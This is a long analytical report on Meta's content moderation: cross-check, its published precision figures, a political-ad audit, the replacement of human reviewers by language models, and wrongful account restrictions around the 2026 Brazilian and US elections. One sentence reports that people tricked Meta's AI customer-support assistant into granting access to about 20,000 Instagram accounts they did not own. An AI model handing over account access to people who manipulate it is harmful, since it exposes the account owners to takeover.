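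Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* reports that about 660,000 users and entities were on the cross-check lists in October 2021. They included politicians, government bodies, publishers, celebrities and valuable advertisers, as well as human rights defenders and dissidents whom opponents might target with mass false reports. Until September 2020, most Meta employees could add an account to the lists.

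The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, from December 2022, describes two routes to extra review. If software or a reviewer finds that a listed account has broken a rule, the post stays up and goes to a regional team. If that team agrees, a more senior team with wider discretion reviews it, and the hardest cases can go on to Meta's leadership. A post can receive up to five reviews. Since 2021 Meta has also used a ranking system to select posts by any user for extra review. The ranking depends on the likely audience, the sensitivity of the topic and the account, the severity of the penalty, and the probability that the flag is wrong. Including that probability gives legitimate posts a priority they don't get when posts are ranked by predicted harm.

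| | Listed accounts | Posts the ranking system picks |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed extra review | Yes | No |
| While the post waits | It stays up | It stays up |
| If no reviewer is free | It keeps waiting | After two to four days, Meta applies the original penalty |
| First decisions that review reversed | 30% to 90%, depending on the period | About 80% in February 2022, about 70% in March–May 2022 |

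Meta calls the last row an overturn rate too, although these reversals come before any penalty or appeal.

For listed accounts, the process ends as soon as any reviewer decides the post breaks no rule. This makes wrongful removals rarer and missed violations more common. If each reviewer independently confirmed 30% of false flags and cleared 10% of rule-breaking posts, Meta would remove 9% of the wrongly flagged posts and leave up 19% of the rule-breaking ones after two extra reviews. After four, the figures would be 0.8% and 34%.

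Delays in review add to the harm. Meta's internal target for the regional team was 12 to 120 hours, depending on severity, but the average time to a final decision was more than five days. It was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Meta told the Board that posts get most of their views soon after they go up, so many rule-breaking posts had probably reached most of their audience before Meta made a decision. When the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, an internal review found that people viewed the video 56 million times before Meta removed it, a delay Meta blamed on a backlog.

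Meta defends the lists by arguing that wrongly deleting a popular page affects everyone who follows it, but a larger audience also increases the harm from a missed violation. If both harms rise together, the decision rule supports more review but not leaving the post up in the meantime. The Board accordingly recommended that Meta hide or remove severe violations while reviewers decide. Meta said it already did this for the most extreme content.

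### Whether scarce review goes to the powerful

The Board's main objection was that the lists took review time away from other users. The same regional teams serve both routes and must review posts from listed accounts first. For example, a hypothetical team can review 1,000 posts a day. On an ordinary day it receives 600 posts from listed accounts and 1,000 picked by the ranking system. It reviews all 600 listed posts and 400 of the others, and the remaining 600 time out. If 70% of those are legitimate, Meta wrongly removes 420. During a campaign both groups grow by half, so the team reviews 900 listed posts and only 100 of the others. Now 1,400 time out and Meta wrongly removes 980, more than twice as many. The real number would probably be lower, because posts at the back of the queue are less likely to have been flagged by mistake and Meta sometimes uses contractors to review more of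 them.

The lists also favoured richer markets. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but 20% of listed accounts and 42% of the posts sent through list-based review. Meta had a team to enrol government officials but no systematic way to find journalists and human rights defenders. An official running for re-election could therefore be better protected than a reporter covering the campaign. The Board could not measure this difference because Meta refused to share the names on the lists, citing privacy law.

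Meta says that cross-check applies the same rules to everyone and that listed accounts are not exempt. The Board disagreed with the first claim because only a few specialist teams can apply exceptions such as newsworthiness. Cross-check sent those teams 0.01% of the posts Meta had identified for enforcement, and it guaranteed that posts from listed accounts would be among them.

Meta also points out that most cross-check reviews now cover posts picked by the ranking system, which may benefit any user. In a March 2023 update to Clegg's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), it agreed to carry out 11 of the Board's 32 recommendations in full and 15 in part, declined five and was still considering one. It promised to separate accounts listed for business reasons from those listed for human rights reasons where possible, and to work with civil society groups to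 find more people to protect.

The recommendations Meta refused concerned openness. Meta would not publicly mark listed accounts because it feared this would attract attackers and false reports and encourage abuse of the system. It rejected a public application process for similar reasons. The risk is serious for a dissident, but the Board wanted compulsory marking only for officials, candidates, media organisations, business partners and other commercially important figures, most of whom are already prominent. In its report on the second half of 2024, Meta said it could not disclose how many accounts it had added to the lists, so outsiders can't check whether the balance has changed.

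Meta also promised to eliminate the backlog. For sudden surges, it considered letting listed posts time out, as other posts do, and applying the first decision. That would shorten delays and treat listed and ordinary users more alike. But review had reversed between 30% and 90% of first decisions on listed accounts, so in an election surge the change could remove rule-breaking posts sooner but also wrongly remove more politicians' posts.

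In March 2025 Meta asked the Board how to extend cross-check to more users. According to Meta's report on the first half of that year, the discussions led the company to invest more in a system that sends a post to several reviewers and follows the majority. This could give ordinary users some of the protection that listed accounts have. But the same system required two reviewers to agree before the Colombian cartoon went into the bank, and a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the reviewers share.

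## Meta's published error rates and its replacement of reviewers with AI

Cross-check adds reviewers before Meta acts on a post. In January 2025 the company chose a cheaper way to prevent wrongful removals by letting its software act on fewer posts. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said there were "just too many mistakes and too much censorship", according to a Tech Policy Press transcript. Meta's software would now scan for illegal content and severe violations such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud. For milder violations, Meta would mostly wait for user reports. It also raised its thresholds for removal and relaxed some rules on subjects such as immigration and gender.

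According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. This estimate excludes actions against large spam attacks.

Checking only posts that users have reported can raise precision a great deal, even if the classifier stays the same. In the worked example, the classifier scanned everything, 0.3% of posts broke a rule, and only 19% of its flags were right. If it checks only reported posts and 10% of those break a rule, its precision rises to about 90%, because it sees far fewer legitimate posts that it could misjudge. During a campaign, though, people also report opponents whose posts they merely dislike. If only 2% of reported posts break a rule, precision falls to 62%.

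The drawback is that a rule-breaking post stays up if nobody complains, and a threat shared among people who approve of it may never draw a complaint. Fortune (2025) reported that Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, was more worried by this change than by the end of Meta's US fact-checking programme, which got most of the attention. EFF welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many mistakes, and hoped Meta would extend the lighter enforcement beyond the most heated American political topics.

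### What Meta reported afterwards

Meta announced in its first-quarter report for 2025 that it had halved its mistakes in the United States. It had switched off automated systems that made too many errors, given other classifiers more information, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a total fall in mistakes of more than 75% "on a weekly basis". Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) then reported worldwide precision, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed a bug that had briefly more than doubled false positives. The table shows these results alongside the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, measured as a share of views.

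| Quarter | Mistakes, as Meta reported them | Violent and graphic content |
|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 10–20% of December removals possibly wrong | 0.06–0.07% |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | US mistakes halved | About 0.09% |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% | Higher, no figure given |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | Precision above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | Steady rate of mistakes, apart from the bug | 0.15–0.16% |
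| Apr–Jun 2026 | Precision about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

The number of mistaken removals can fall because a platform's decisions improve or because it removes fewer posts. If it removes a million posts with a precision of 85%, it makes 150,000 mistakes. If it then removes only 500,000 at the same precision, it makes 75,000. SMEX, a digital-rights group, objected to Meta's figures on these grounds. Meta removed less in early 2025 across a range of policy areas, which probably explains part of the fall in its mistakes.

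Why mistakes fell matters for predicting what will happen if Meta widens its scanning again in a crisis, though it hardly matters to a speaker whose legitimate post stays up. Mistakes would stay below their old level if the software became more accurate, but would return to it if the software was only scanning less.

Meta described the prevalence of harmful content as largely unchanged, with a few exceptions each quarter, but the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook roughly tripled in eighteen months. Meta attributed part of the increase in the first quarter of 2025, and the increase in the second, to its effort to reduce mistakes. It attributed the third-quarter rise mostly to changes in how reviewers label the samples, and the 2026 rise to real-world events. Meta's published figures don't separate the effects of these causes, so nobody outside the company can calculate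 how much extra violent content resulted from each avoided mistake.

### From one removal in ten to one post in a thousand

Meta summed up its third quarter of 2025 with two numbers. About one in ten of the items it removed was a mistake, and fewer than one in 1,000 of all items that people posted disappeared by mistake. They describe the same errors with different denominators:

share of all posts wrongly removed = share of posts removed × (1 − precision).

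Meta removed less than 1% of everything posted, and about 10% of those removals were wrong. That means it wrongly removed fewer than about one in 1,000 posts.

Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, or about 570,000 wrongful removals a day across both platforms. Dividing each count by that platform's error rate gives at least 365 million removals on Facebook and 125 million on Instagram.

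The true share of posts wrongly removed was probably well below one in 1,000. Meta refers to hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and if the total was 200 billion, the rate was about one in 3,800. But a low rate is weak evidence of good judgment, because it depends mainly on how little a platform removes. A platform that deleted one post in 2,000 at random would also stay below one in 1,000, although nearly all its removals would be wrong. Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is a better measure of the decisions.

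### What the averages leave out

Meta calculates its headline precision over all removals, so the figure mostly reflects spam, which Meta removes most. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam items a quarter but on fewer than 10 million under its rule on violence and incitement, which covers threats against politicians and calls to storm a parliament. Suppose Facebook removes 350 million spam items with a precision of 92%, and 10 million items for violence and incitement with a precision of 95%. The overall precision is 92.1%. If half of the removals for violence and incitement were wrong, the overall precision would still be 90.8%.

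Meta knows about this problem and measures each type of violation separately before adding up its false positives, but its headline figure is a single percentage for each platform. Political speech has no category of its own, so mistakes about it could fall under violence, hateful conduct, bullying or dangerous organisations. The December 2024 estimate left out large spam attacks while the later counts include spam, so the improvement from "one to two in ten" to "one in ten" may partly reflect a change in what Meta counted.

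Errors in small languages are even harder to detect. Meta samples posts in multiple languages to estimate global precision. Where it has too few samples to measure a category reliably, it uses the precision of the next broader group. This is a sensible way to estimate a total, but if the method assigned Oromo posts the average for a larger group of languages, a high error rate in Oromo would not show up in the published figure.

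Quarterly averages also hide short failures. Suppose mistakes run at a steady 570,000 a day and a bug doubles them for three days. About 1.7 million more legitimate posts would disappear, yet the quarter's precision would fall only from 90% to 89.7%. That average would be almost the same whether the bug struck in the three days before a vote or in a quiet week. Meta described the bug of late 2025 as lasting a "very brief period" and did not name the dates or the kind of posts affected. Since 2026 Meta has published its reports every six months instead of every three, to match the timetable of the filings that European law requires.

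Meta's figures count content, but disabling an account is a heavier penalty than deleting a post because it also stops the owner from posting again. The Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* (2026) upheld the permanent closure of an account used to threaten a journalist, but raised due-process concerns about how Meta disables accounts in general. More than 750 people and groups sent comments, and many described bans without an explanation or a working appeal, and appeals that software seemed to have decided alone, according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*. People with grievances are the most likely to comment, so the comments show what kinds of failure occur but not how often.

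Lesser penalties imposed by mistake can also persist. Meta lets users clear a first, less severe strike by completing a lesson on its rules, and more than two million strikes had been cleared this way by August 2025. This suits people who broke a rule they didn't know, but an innocent user has to complete the same lesson or appeal. Precision figures based on removals also leave out legitimate posts that Meta keeps up but shows to fewer people.

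The last gap is that a removal can count as correct even if the rule behind it was mistaken. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how people check a sample of the posts that Meta acted on, applying its policies as written. Two people may label the same post, and a third then settles any disagreement. While "tugeges" was on the slur list, a labeller who followed the list would have marked the deletion of the Kenyan comment as correct. Labellers may also lean towards the original decision if they know that Meta has already acted on every post they see, just as Schroeder's annotators leaned towards GPT-4's labels when they could see them. Meta's margins of error account for sampling error but not for this kind of bias.

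Outsiders have little to check these figures against. In Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), managers vouched for the controls behind its enforcement metrics, but only for the last quarter of 2021, long before the company published precision figures.

### An outside check on political advertisements

Facebook's ads have been easier for outsiders to study than its posts, because a public library shows every ad that is running. Advertisers must declare ads about elections, politics or certain social issues and disclose who paid for them. Facebook takes down a running ad if it decides the ad is political and undeclared. A false positive is a non-political ad removed as political, and a false negative is an undeclared political ad that keeps running.

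For *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (2022), Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 pages between July 2020 and February 2021, a period that included the US presidential election. Three of the researchers then reviewed a random sample of 300 American ads that Facebook had marked as political but undeclared, applying Facebook's definition as closely as they could. They judged 166 (55%) not political and 65 (22%) political, and could not agree on the remaining 69.

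The paper's precision figure of 0.45 counts all 69 disputed cases as correct detections. Excluding them lowers it to 0.28. Almost a quarter of the ads in the sample were for ordinary products or services. One example in Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* is a Las Vegas Ford dealer's invitation to see its new cars. Many other errors involved ads about health or COVID-19, where Facebook's test of whether an advertisement "seeks to influence public opinion" is hard for anyone to apply.

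Facebook later restored 1,413 of the advertisements it had taken down. Extrapolating from their sample, Le Pochat and colleagues estimated that it had taken down 67,433 by mistake, so Facebook corrected about 2% of its mistakes. This is direct evidence that a platform can reverse far fewer decisions than it gets wrong, which could only be inferred from YouTube's appeal figures.

The researchers counted missed advertisements on pages that clearly belonged to politicians, parties and other political organisations, which must declare every advertisement they run. These pages left 122,973 advertisements undeclared, and Facebook caught 6,010 of them, or 4.9%. The share of political advertisements that Facebook missed ranged from 0.85% in the United States to between 30% and 45% in Argentina, North Macedonia and Malaysia. The American share was low mainly because most political pages there declared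 their advertisements without prompting. Facebook caught 416 of the 11,356 that American pages did not declare, or 3.7%.

Enforcement was also weak when the rules changed suddenly. After the November 2020 election, Facebook temporarily banned political ads in the United States. Over the following weeks, 1,018 pages that had previously run only declared political ads ran 71,426 undeclared ones.

The audit is limited evidence about how Meta removes posts today. It tested a disclosure rule, and Facebook's systems have changed a great deal since 2021. It also covered only advertisements that had passed an initial review, in which Facebook said it had rejected 3.3 million American submissions. The remaining advertisements were probably harder to judge, so the precision of the whole system may have been higher than 0.45.

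*Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021) reports an earlier test in which six people tried to place 238 advertisements on Facebook in autumn 2018. The advertisements covered subjects that a careless checker might mistake for politics, such as Veterans Day events and national parks. Facebook wrongly blocked ten of them, or 4.2%, while Google blocked none. The 4.2% is compatible with the 55% because it is the share of legitimate advertisements that Facebook blocked, while 55% is the share of its detections that were wrong.

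### Language models take over the review queue

Meta first used large language models in review to remove flags from the queue when the models were highly confident that a post broke no rule. This gave people more time for the doubtful posts, and an error could only leave up a post that broke the rules. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would also use language models for enforcement wherever they consistently beat its existing methods, and that it would rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that these contractors include Accenture.

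By June, language models had replaced half of all human review requests, and Meta aimed for nine in ten for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Summaries of the *Financial Times* article differ on the scope of this goal. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, interprets it as covering virtually all decisions about posts and advertisements, while The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, like heise online, limits it to some types of content.

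The *Financial Times* put the expected savings at billions of dollars a year, which its sources linked to the cost of Meta's AI investments. Meta disputes this and says the purpose is quality. *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Meta cut about 8,000 jobs and moved another 7,000 employees that spring. Those company-wide totals cover far more than moderation.

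In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says that before deploying a model, it compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and requires it to meet set accuracy benchmarks. Staff then keep tracking the model's accuracy after deployment. Meta also promises that people will keep deciding appeals over disabled accounts, but it makes no such promise for appeals over single posts.

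Meta's early results come from areas that have little to do with political argument. One system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another found 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no team had caught. User reports about impersonation of the most imitated celebrities fell by over 80%. Whether an account is pretending to be a singer has a definite answer, but the people in Tonneau's study agreed only moderately on what counted as hateful.

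Meta's broadest claim is that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the improvement is modest. For example, if people made 90 correct removals and 10 wrongful ones, the new systems would make 99 correct removals and 8.7 wrongful ones, raising precision from 90% to about 92%.

Employees gave the *Guardian* a very different account in November 2026. According to Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026), they described "skeleton teams", some with half or two-thirds of their former staff, and teams that no longer existed when a colleague tried to reach them. They said the software often missed nuance, especially outside English, and took down posts that broke no rule. Users also found it harder to get mistakes fixed, even if they knew somebody at Meta. A second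 summary, bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), instead puts the cuts at half to two-thirds, which would leave some teams with a third of their staff. Meta cited its test results and appeals process in response, and called claims of political bias in enforcement baseless.

Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, a sixfold rise in the monthly rate. Part of the rise may come from more people knowing where to report a takedown. According to bdnews24.com, monitoring groups also reported surges in restrictions on Facebook and Instagram accounts around political events in Brazil, the EU, Turkey and the United States.

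The anonymous employees are good witnesses to the state of their own teams and the errors that reached them, but they can't measure an average over millions of decisions. Meta can, though it has released only the averages. The test results also depend on which reviewers Meta compared its models with. The models would look better against reviewers who were short of time than against a fully staffed team. Meta's promised comparison with its most experienced reviewers would avoid this problem, if it is the comparison behind the 13%.

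### How fewer mistakes can mean larger failures

Both accounts could be true. One reason is that an average can improve while a small category gets much worse. Imagine a million decisions, of which 20,000 concern political posts in smaller languages:

| | Ordinary posts (980,000) | Political posts in smaller languages (20,000) | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% wrong: 98,000 | 20% wrong: 4,000 | 102,000 |
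| Language model | 7.8% wrong: 76,440 | 60% wrong: 12,000 | 88,440 |

In a hypothetical case that fits both Meta's claim and the employees' complaint, the model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but three times as many about politics.

The other reason is that a model's errors are more alike than those of many people. Suppose a new campaign slogan appears in 10,000 legitimate posts. If different reviewers judge them and each independently errs 10% of the time, they wrongly remove about 1,000. Suppose instead that a single model judges every post and misclassifies 8.7% of new slogans, an error rate 13% lower than the reviewers'. It removes all 10,000 posts when it misclassifies the slogan and none when it doesn't. Over many slogans, it wrongly removes an average of 870 posts per slogan, fewer than the reviewers, but for about one slogan in eleven it removes every post.

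The spread around the average depends on the correlation ρ between errors on different posts, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when every post gets the same verdict. For n posts and an error rate e, the standard deviation of the number of wrongful removals is

√( n·e·(1 − e)·[1 + (n − 1)ρ] ).

| Who judges the 10,000 posts | e | ρ | Average wrongful removals | Standard deviation | Chance of losing more than half |
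|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers | 10% | 0 | 1,000 | 30 | Practically none |
| Reviewers with slightly shared errors | 10% | 0.01 | 1,000 | 301 | Below 1% |
| One model, same verdict each time | 8.7% | 1 | 870 | 2,818 | 8.7% |

Real systems fall between these cases. A model that reads the text around a slogan may treat two posts containing it differently. Reviewers share errors when they follow the same bad instructions, as the seven who cleared the Brazilian general's video may have done. Meta trains its models partly on past human decisions, so a model can learn a misunderstanding that reviewers shared and apply it with fewer exceptions.

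Meta had used Google's Gemini for this work and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Switching models changes how a large share of reviews are decided all at once, whereas a review team usually changes a few people at a time. A single weakness in an AI system can also affect many accounts. According to Hutchinson, people tricked Meta's AI customer support assistant into giving them access to accounts they did not own, affecting about 20,000 Instagram accounts.

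Shared errors also weaken later safeguards. If the model that removed a post also decides the appeal, it is likely to repeat its error, and the platform cannot learn from disagreement between reviewers that a slogan is confusing. In March 2026 Meta announced that it was also beginning to use AI to help measure the prevalence of violations. If the measuring and enforcing models both fail to recognise a new kind of threat, the threat will stay up and go uncounted.

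A single model has an advantage over thousands of reviewers because one correction can reach every later decision at once. How much speech an error removes therefore depends on how soon somebody finds it. Measuring precision near 90% to within three percentage points takes a sample of about 384 removed posts. Doing that every week in 30 languages, with two people reading each post at 100 posts an hour, would take about 29 working days of reviewers' time a week, or roughly six full-time staff. These samples would still miss a slogan that appeared in only a few removed posts, so the platform would also have to watch for clusters of appeals about similar posts, as it should have done with the Colombian cartoon. Both checks need people who know the language and the campaign and have time to look.

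## October 2026: wrongful restrictions before the votes in Brazil and the United States

In October 2026 Meta had to find and undo its own mistakes during two election campaigns. Brazil held a presidential election on 4 October and a runoff on 25 October, and the United States held its midterms on 3 November. In those weeks Meta restricted accounts belonging to Brazil's president, an American protest movement and a Senate candidate in Florida. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports that the company blamed errors in its own systems each time.

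### Brazil, from the petition to the runoff

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was running against Flávio Bolsonaro, a son of the president he had beaten in 2022. On 10 October, Lula's campaign went to the Superior Electoral Court, which organises Brazil's elections and rules on disputes about them. It accused Meta of favouring Bolsonaro through biased algorithms and AI restrictions, and said Meta had limited the sharing of some of Lula's posts. It also complained about Meta's automatic translation, which had turned the comment "Flávio futuro presidiário!!" (Flávio, future prisoner) into "Flávio future president!!".

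Meta acknowledged that Lula's accounts had faced restrictions but blamed "unrelated global technical glitches", according to an Associated Press report cited by Legum (2026) in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*. The newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* reported on internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had been restricted compared with Bolsonaro's, and engineers mentioned technical failures.

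On 15 October the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. It found the company's first response insufficient, and on 19 October it gave Meta 24 hours to prove that it had not restricted either candidate. According to Reuters, which Wallace cites, Meta's filing listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. But in JC's *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições* (2026), a report from the state news agency Agência Brasil, the judge in charge said he had ordered 17 measures of clarification. If these are the same 17, Meta promised the two-hour review in response to a court order, while facing a daily fine.

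Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case and said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. The electoral prosecutor's office told the court that Meta had not fully complied and had not properly explained how its AI tool treats content about each candidate. It also argued that the errors differed between the candidates, which undermined Meta's technical explanation.

On 14 October, after more than a thousand reports of blocks from ordinary users, federal prosecutors opened an inquiry into Meta and X and gave both companies five days to explain, according to Jornal de Brasília's *MPF apura moderação de conteúdo da Meta e do X* (2026). Meta admitted that it had automatically blocked 206,910 items between 1 and 5 October, the days around the first round. The prosecutors found that many of these blocks had no individual justification, according to CTRL+Z's *#MetaAssumeEsseBO* (2026), a newsletter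 from one of the four groups whose complaints prompted the prosecutors' later action. The stated reason for some blocks was terrorism or child sexual exploitation. Oliveira (2026), in *Ministério Público encurrala Meta para barrar bloqueios e restrições nas eleições*, notes that groups supporting Lula were among those accused of terrorism.

By 17 October a federal court had ordered Meta to restore student accounts in the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul. Jornal de Uberaba's *Justiça Federal manda Meta restabelecer contas estudantis do RS* (2026) reports that Meta had taken them down after they posted in support of Lula, though the timing alone doesn't show that the posts were the reason. On 17 October, Brazil's Justice Ministry also asked prosecutors for an audit of Meta's algorithms and for the reversal of unexplained restrictions before the runoff, according to Fontes (2026), in *Governo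 aciona MPF contra Meta e propõe multa de R$ 500 mil*. The ministry is part of Lula's government, which had a stake in the result.

On 21 October the prosecutors sued Meta in federal court in Rio Grande do Sul to protect the accounts of students, journalists and social movements, and asked for the accounts to be restored immediately (Maia, 2026, *MPF entra com ação para Meta não barrar perfis de estudantes*). They cited more than a thousand cases of disproportionate moderation. They also asked for human review of the decisions and a penalty of 500,000 reais per account if Meta does not comply (Nery, 2026, *MPF pede à Justiça que Meta restaure contas suspensas durante período eleitoral*). The same day, a separate prosecutors' office for citizens' rights sent Meta a formal recommendation that called the company's answers so far generic and insufficient.

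Four days later Lula won the runoff with 51.8% of the valid votes.

### What the fine punished

On 10 November, sixteen days after the runoff, the electoral court unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais, or about $1.5 million. The fine covered three days at 500,000 reais and six days at 1 million, according to *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens* (Macia, 2026). The judge in charge, Marco Aurélio Bellizze, said that Meta had answered late and incompletely, and had obeyed some orders only in part or not at all. Meta had replaced the court's deadlines with its own. It had also submitted reports in English, aggregated data and generic statements, which made its claims hard to check. *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão sobre eleições* (Maia, 2026) also gives missed deadlines and incomplete information as the grounds.

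The court therefore fined Meta for its response to the court's orders. It did not find that Meta had deliberately tried to tilt the election. Bellizze said such a finding would need "robust proof" of intent, produced in the appropriate proceedings. The court also refused requests to raise the fine to 10 million reais and to penalise Meta for an affront to the dignity of the court.

Bellizze accepted that Meta had taken steps to reduce a difference in how its AI tool treated the candidates, but said the company had not proved that the tool treated them identically. The court is still investigating whether Meta favoured a candidate and has set no date for a final judgment.

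The headline of Jornal de Brasília's *Multa de R$ 7,5 mi aplicada à Meta por tratamento desigual* (2026) attributes the fine to unequal treatment, but the summary below it correctly gives the unmet orders as the reason. The money goes to the public fund that finances Brazil's political parties, not to Lula's party as damages.

Meta called the accusations "false and unfounded" and said there was no proof that it had treated the candidates unequally. It argued that outside studies that claimed to find bias had ignored differences in the campaigns' digital strategies and repeated views of the same videos. Both could matter, since a campaign that posts more videos, or whose supporters replay them, will get more views under the same algorithm. Outsiders can't easily test this defence because the court kept Meta's technical documents about its algorithms secret. Lula's campaign is allowed to see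 the other documents, but it can read some of them only at the court's registry and can't copy those.

The sum is small for Meta. The company takes in $1.5 million about every four minutes, based on Wallace's figure of $201 billion in annual revenue.

### The No Kings account

No Kings, a coalition that organises nationwide protests against President Donald Trump, held thousands of events on Saturday 17 October to encourage early voting in the midterms. At about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, at the height of the protests, Meta took the coalition's main Instagram account offline. The account came back after about 90 minutes, but its administrators could not post until after 5 p.m., at least three and a half hours after it went offline.

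That afternoon, the coalition demanded that Meta make sure this never happened again "to any account" (DeFrank, 2026, *No Kings Instagram Account Disappears Amid Nationwide Trump Protests*). Shortly after 6 p.m., Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, apologised. He said very frequent posting, sharing or commenting can trigger automated systems, and that this had happened to No Kings. The coalition replied that it had posted "only a handful of times" in the previous 24 hours and had livestreamed to thousands.

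The next day Stone gave a different explanation. Meta's security systems had detected someone using a tool based on Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to read profiles, posts and hashtags. He said the volume of requests had risen about fourfold, in bursts, on the day of the protests. Meta's automated protections classified the requests as bot traffic and wrongly shut the account.

The first explanation is about what an account publishes and the second is about what someone reads, so the coalition's answer that it had hardly posted is a good reply to the first but doesn't contradict the second. Meta has the logs that could settle the matter, and the coalition should be able to find out whether anyone with access to its account ran such a tool. A company might change its explanation because it answered before it had finished investigating or because its first excuse had failed, and the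 change alone can't show which.

The coalition also said it had received reports that posts about No Kings and early voting were inaccessible or seemed suppressed across Meta's platforms. These reports are harder to assess than the suspension, which Meta admits, because a post can be hard to find for many reasons and users can't see how a platform ranks it. The coalition sent two letters to Zuckerberg asking for public answers. The 50501 Movement, another protest group, said he had not substantively addressed them.

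### A candidate's page in Florida

On the evening of 27 October, ten days after the No Kings suspension and a week before election day, Meta took down "Latinos Con Angie", an Instagram account belonging to the campaign of Angie Nixon, the Democratic candidate for US Senate in Florida. The campaign was using the account to post from a get-out-the-vote rally in Osceola County, which has a large Puerto Rican community. Nixon was running against Ashley Moody, the Republican incumbent.

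The notice that Nixon shared said the account, or activity on it, did not follow Instagram's rules on "account integrity" (Carbonaro, 2026, *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally*). It gave her until 25 April 2027, almost six months after the vote, to appeal before Meta would disable the account. It did not say which activity had broken the rules.

The account was back by early the next morning. The 50501 Movement said it had been down for "well over an hour". Meta blamed its automation, as it had with No Kings.

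### Systems that do not judge the message

Earlier cases of wrongful removal, such as the Kenyan comment or the Colombian cartoon, turned on the meaning of words or pictures. Most of the October cases seem to have started elsewhere:

| Speaker | What Meta restricted | Reported trigger | How the restriction ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lula's campaign | Advertising accounts and the sharing of some posts | Fraud rules; "technical glitches" | The court was still demanding proof of equal treatment on 19 October |
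| No Kings | Main Instagram account | Security system that looks for bots | Visible after 90 minutes; able to post after at least three and a half hours |
| Angie Nixon's campaign | Instagram account for Latino voters | "Account integrity" rule | Restored by the next morning |
| Students in Rio Grande do Sul | Accounts that had posted in favour of Lula | Unclear | A federal court ordered Meta to restore them |

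The Oversight Board (2026) said that Meta had over-enforced its fraud rules against Lula's advertising accounts. Systems meant to stop scammers, bots and account thieves often rely on behaviour, such as how fast an account sends requests or how suddenly its spending changes. Meta has not said publicly which signals led it to restrict Lula's accounts. But a campaign normally buys many more advertisements in its last two weeks than before, and this can resemble a thief quickly using up a stolen account.

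A rule that doesn't mention politics can still affect political speakers far more than others. Suppose a security system suspends any account whose activity reaches four times its usual level. On an ordinary day, perhaps one account in 10,000 does this. On the day of a national protest, perhaps one in ten of the organisers' accounts does. On the day they most need their accounts, the organisers are then a thousand times as likely to be suspended as an account on an ordinary day.

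A better language model would not prevent these mistakes, because they don't come from misinterpreting text. A reviewer fluent in Portuguese could read all of Lula's advertisements and still not know why the fraud system had stopped them. The reviewer would need to know who owns the account and that an election is under way. Checking this should usually take less time than judging whether a joke is a threat. In the decision rule, k is low and c_FP is very high, so the software should almost never act against a known campaign without human review.

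The cost of missing a real attack, c_FN, is also high. A thief who took over a candidate's page a week before the vote could publish a false polling date or collect donations. That is a reason to check flagged pages very quickly and to restrict them as little as possible until the check is done. If Meta's second explanation is right, the suspicious activity in the No Kings case was a tool reading data, and Meta could presumably have blocked the tool's requests while leaving the page visible to the public.

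The Oversight Board said that Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the No Kings error, and that the restrictions on Lula's advertising accounts should have gone to an internal team of experts. It asked why No Kings was not in cross-check, the programme that adds human review before Meta acts on listed accounts. Adding the account would help only if the security system checks the list before it acts. The Board's description of cross-check implies that it should, but Meta did not mention the programme when it explained the suspension.

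The Board also said that Meta still had not published the metrics on its election work that the Board requested after the Brazilian general's case. Meta continues to cite figures such as the number of advertisements stored or accounts removed. These figures measure how much Meta does, and a wrongful removal raises the count of removed accounts just as a correct one does.

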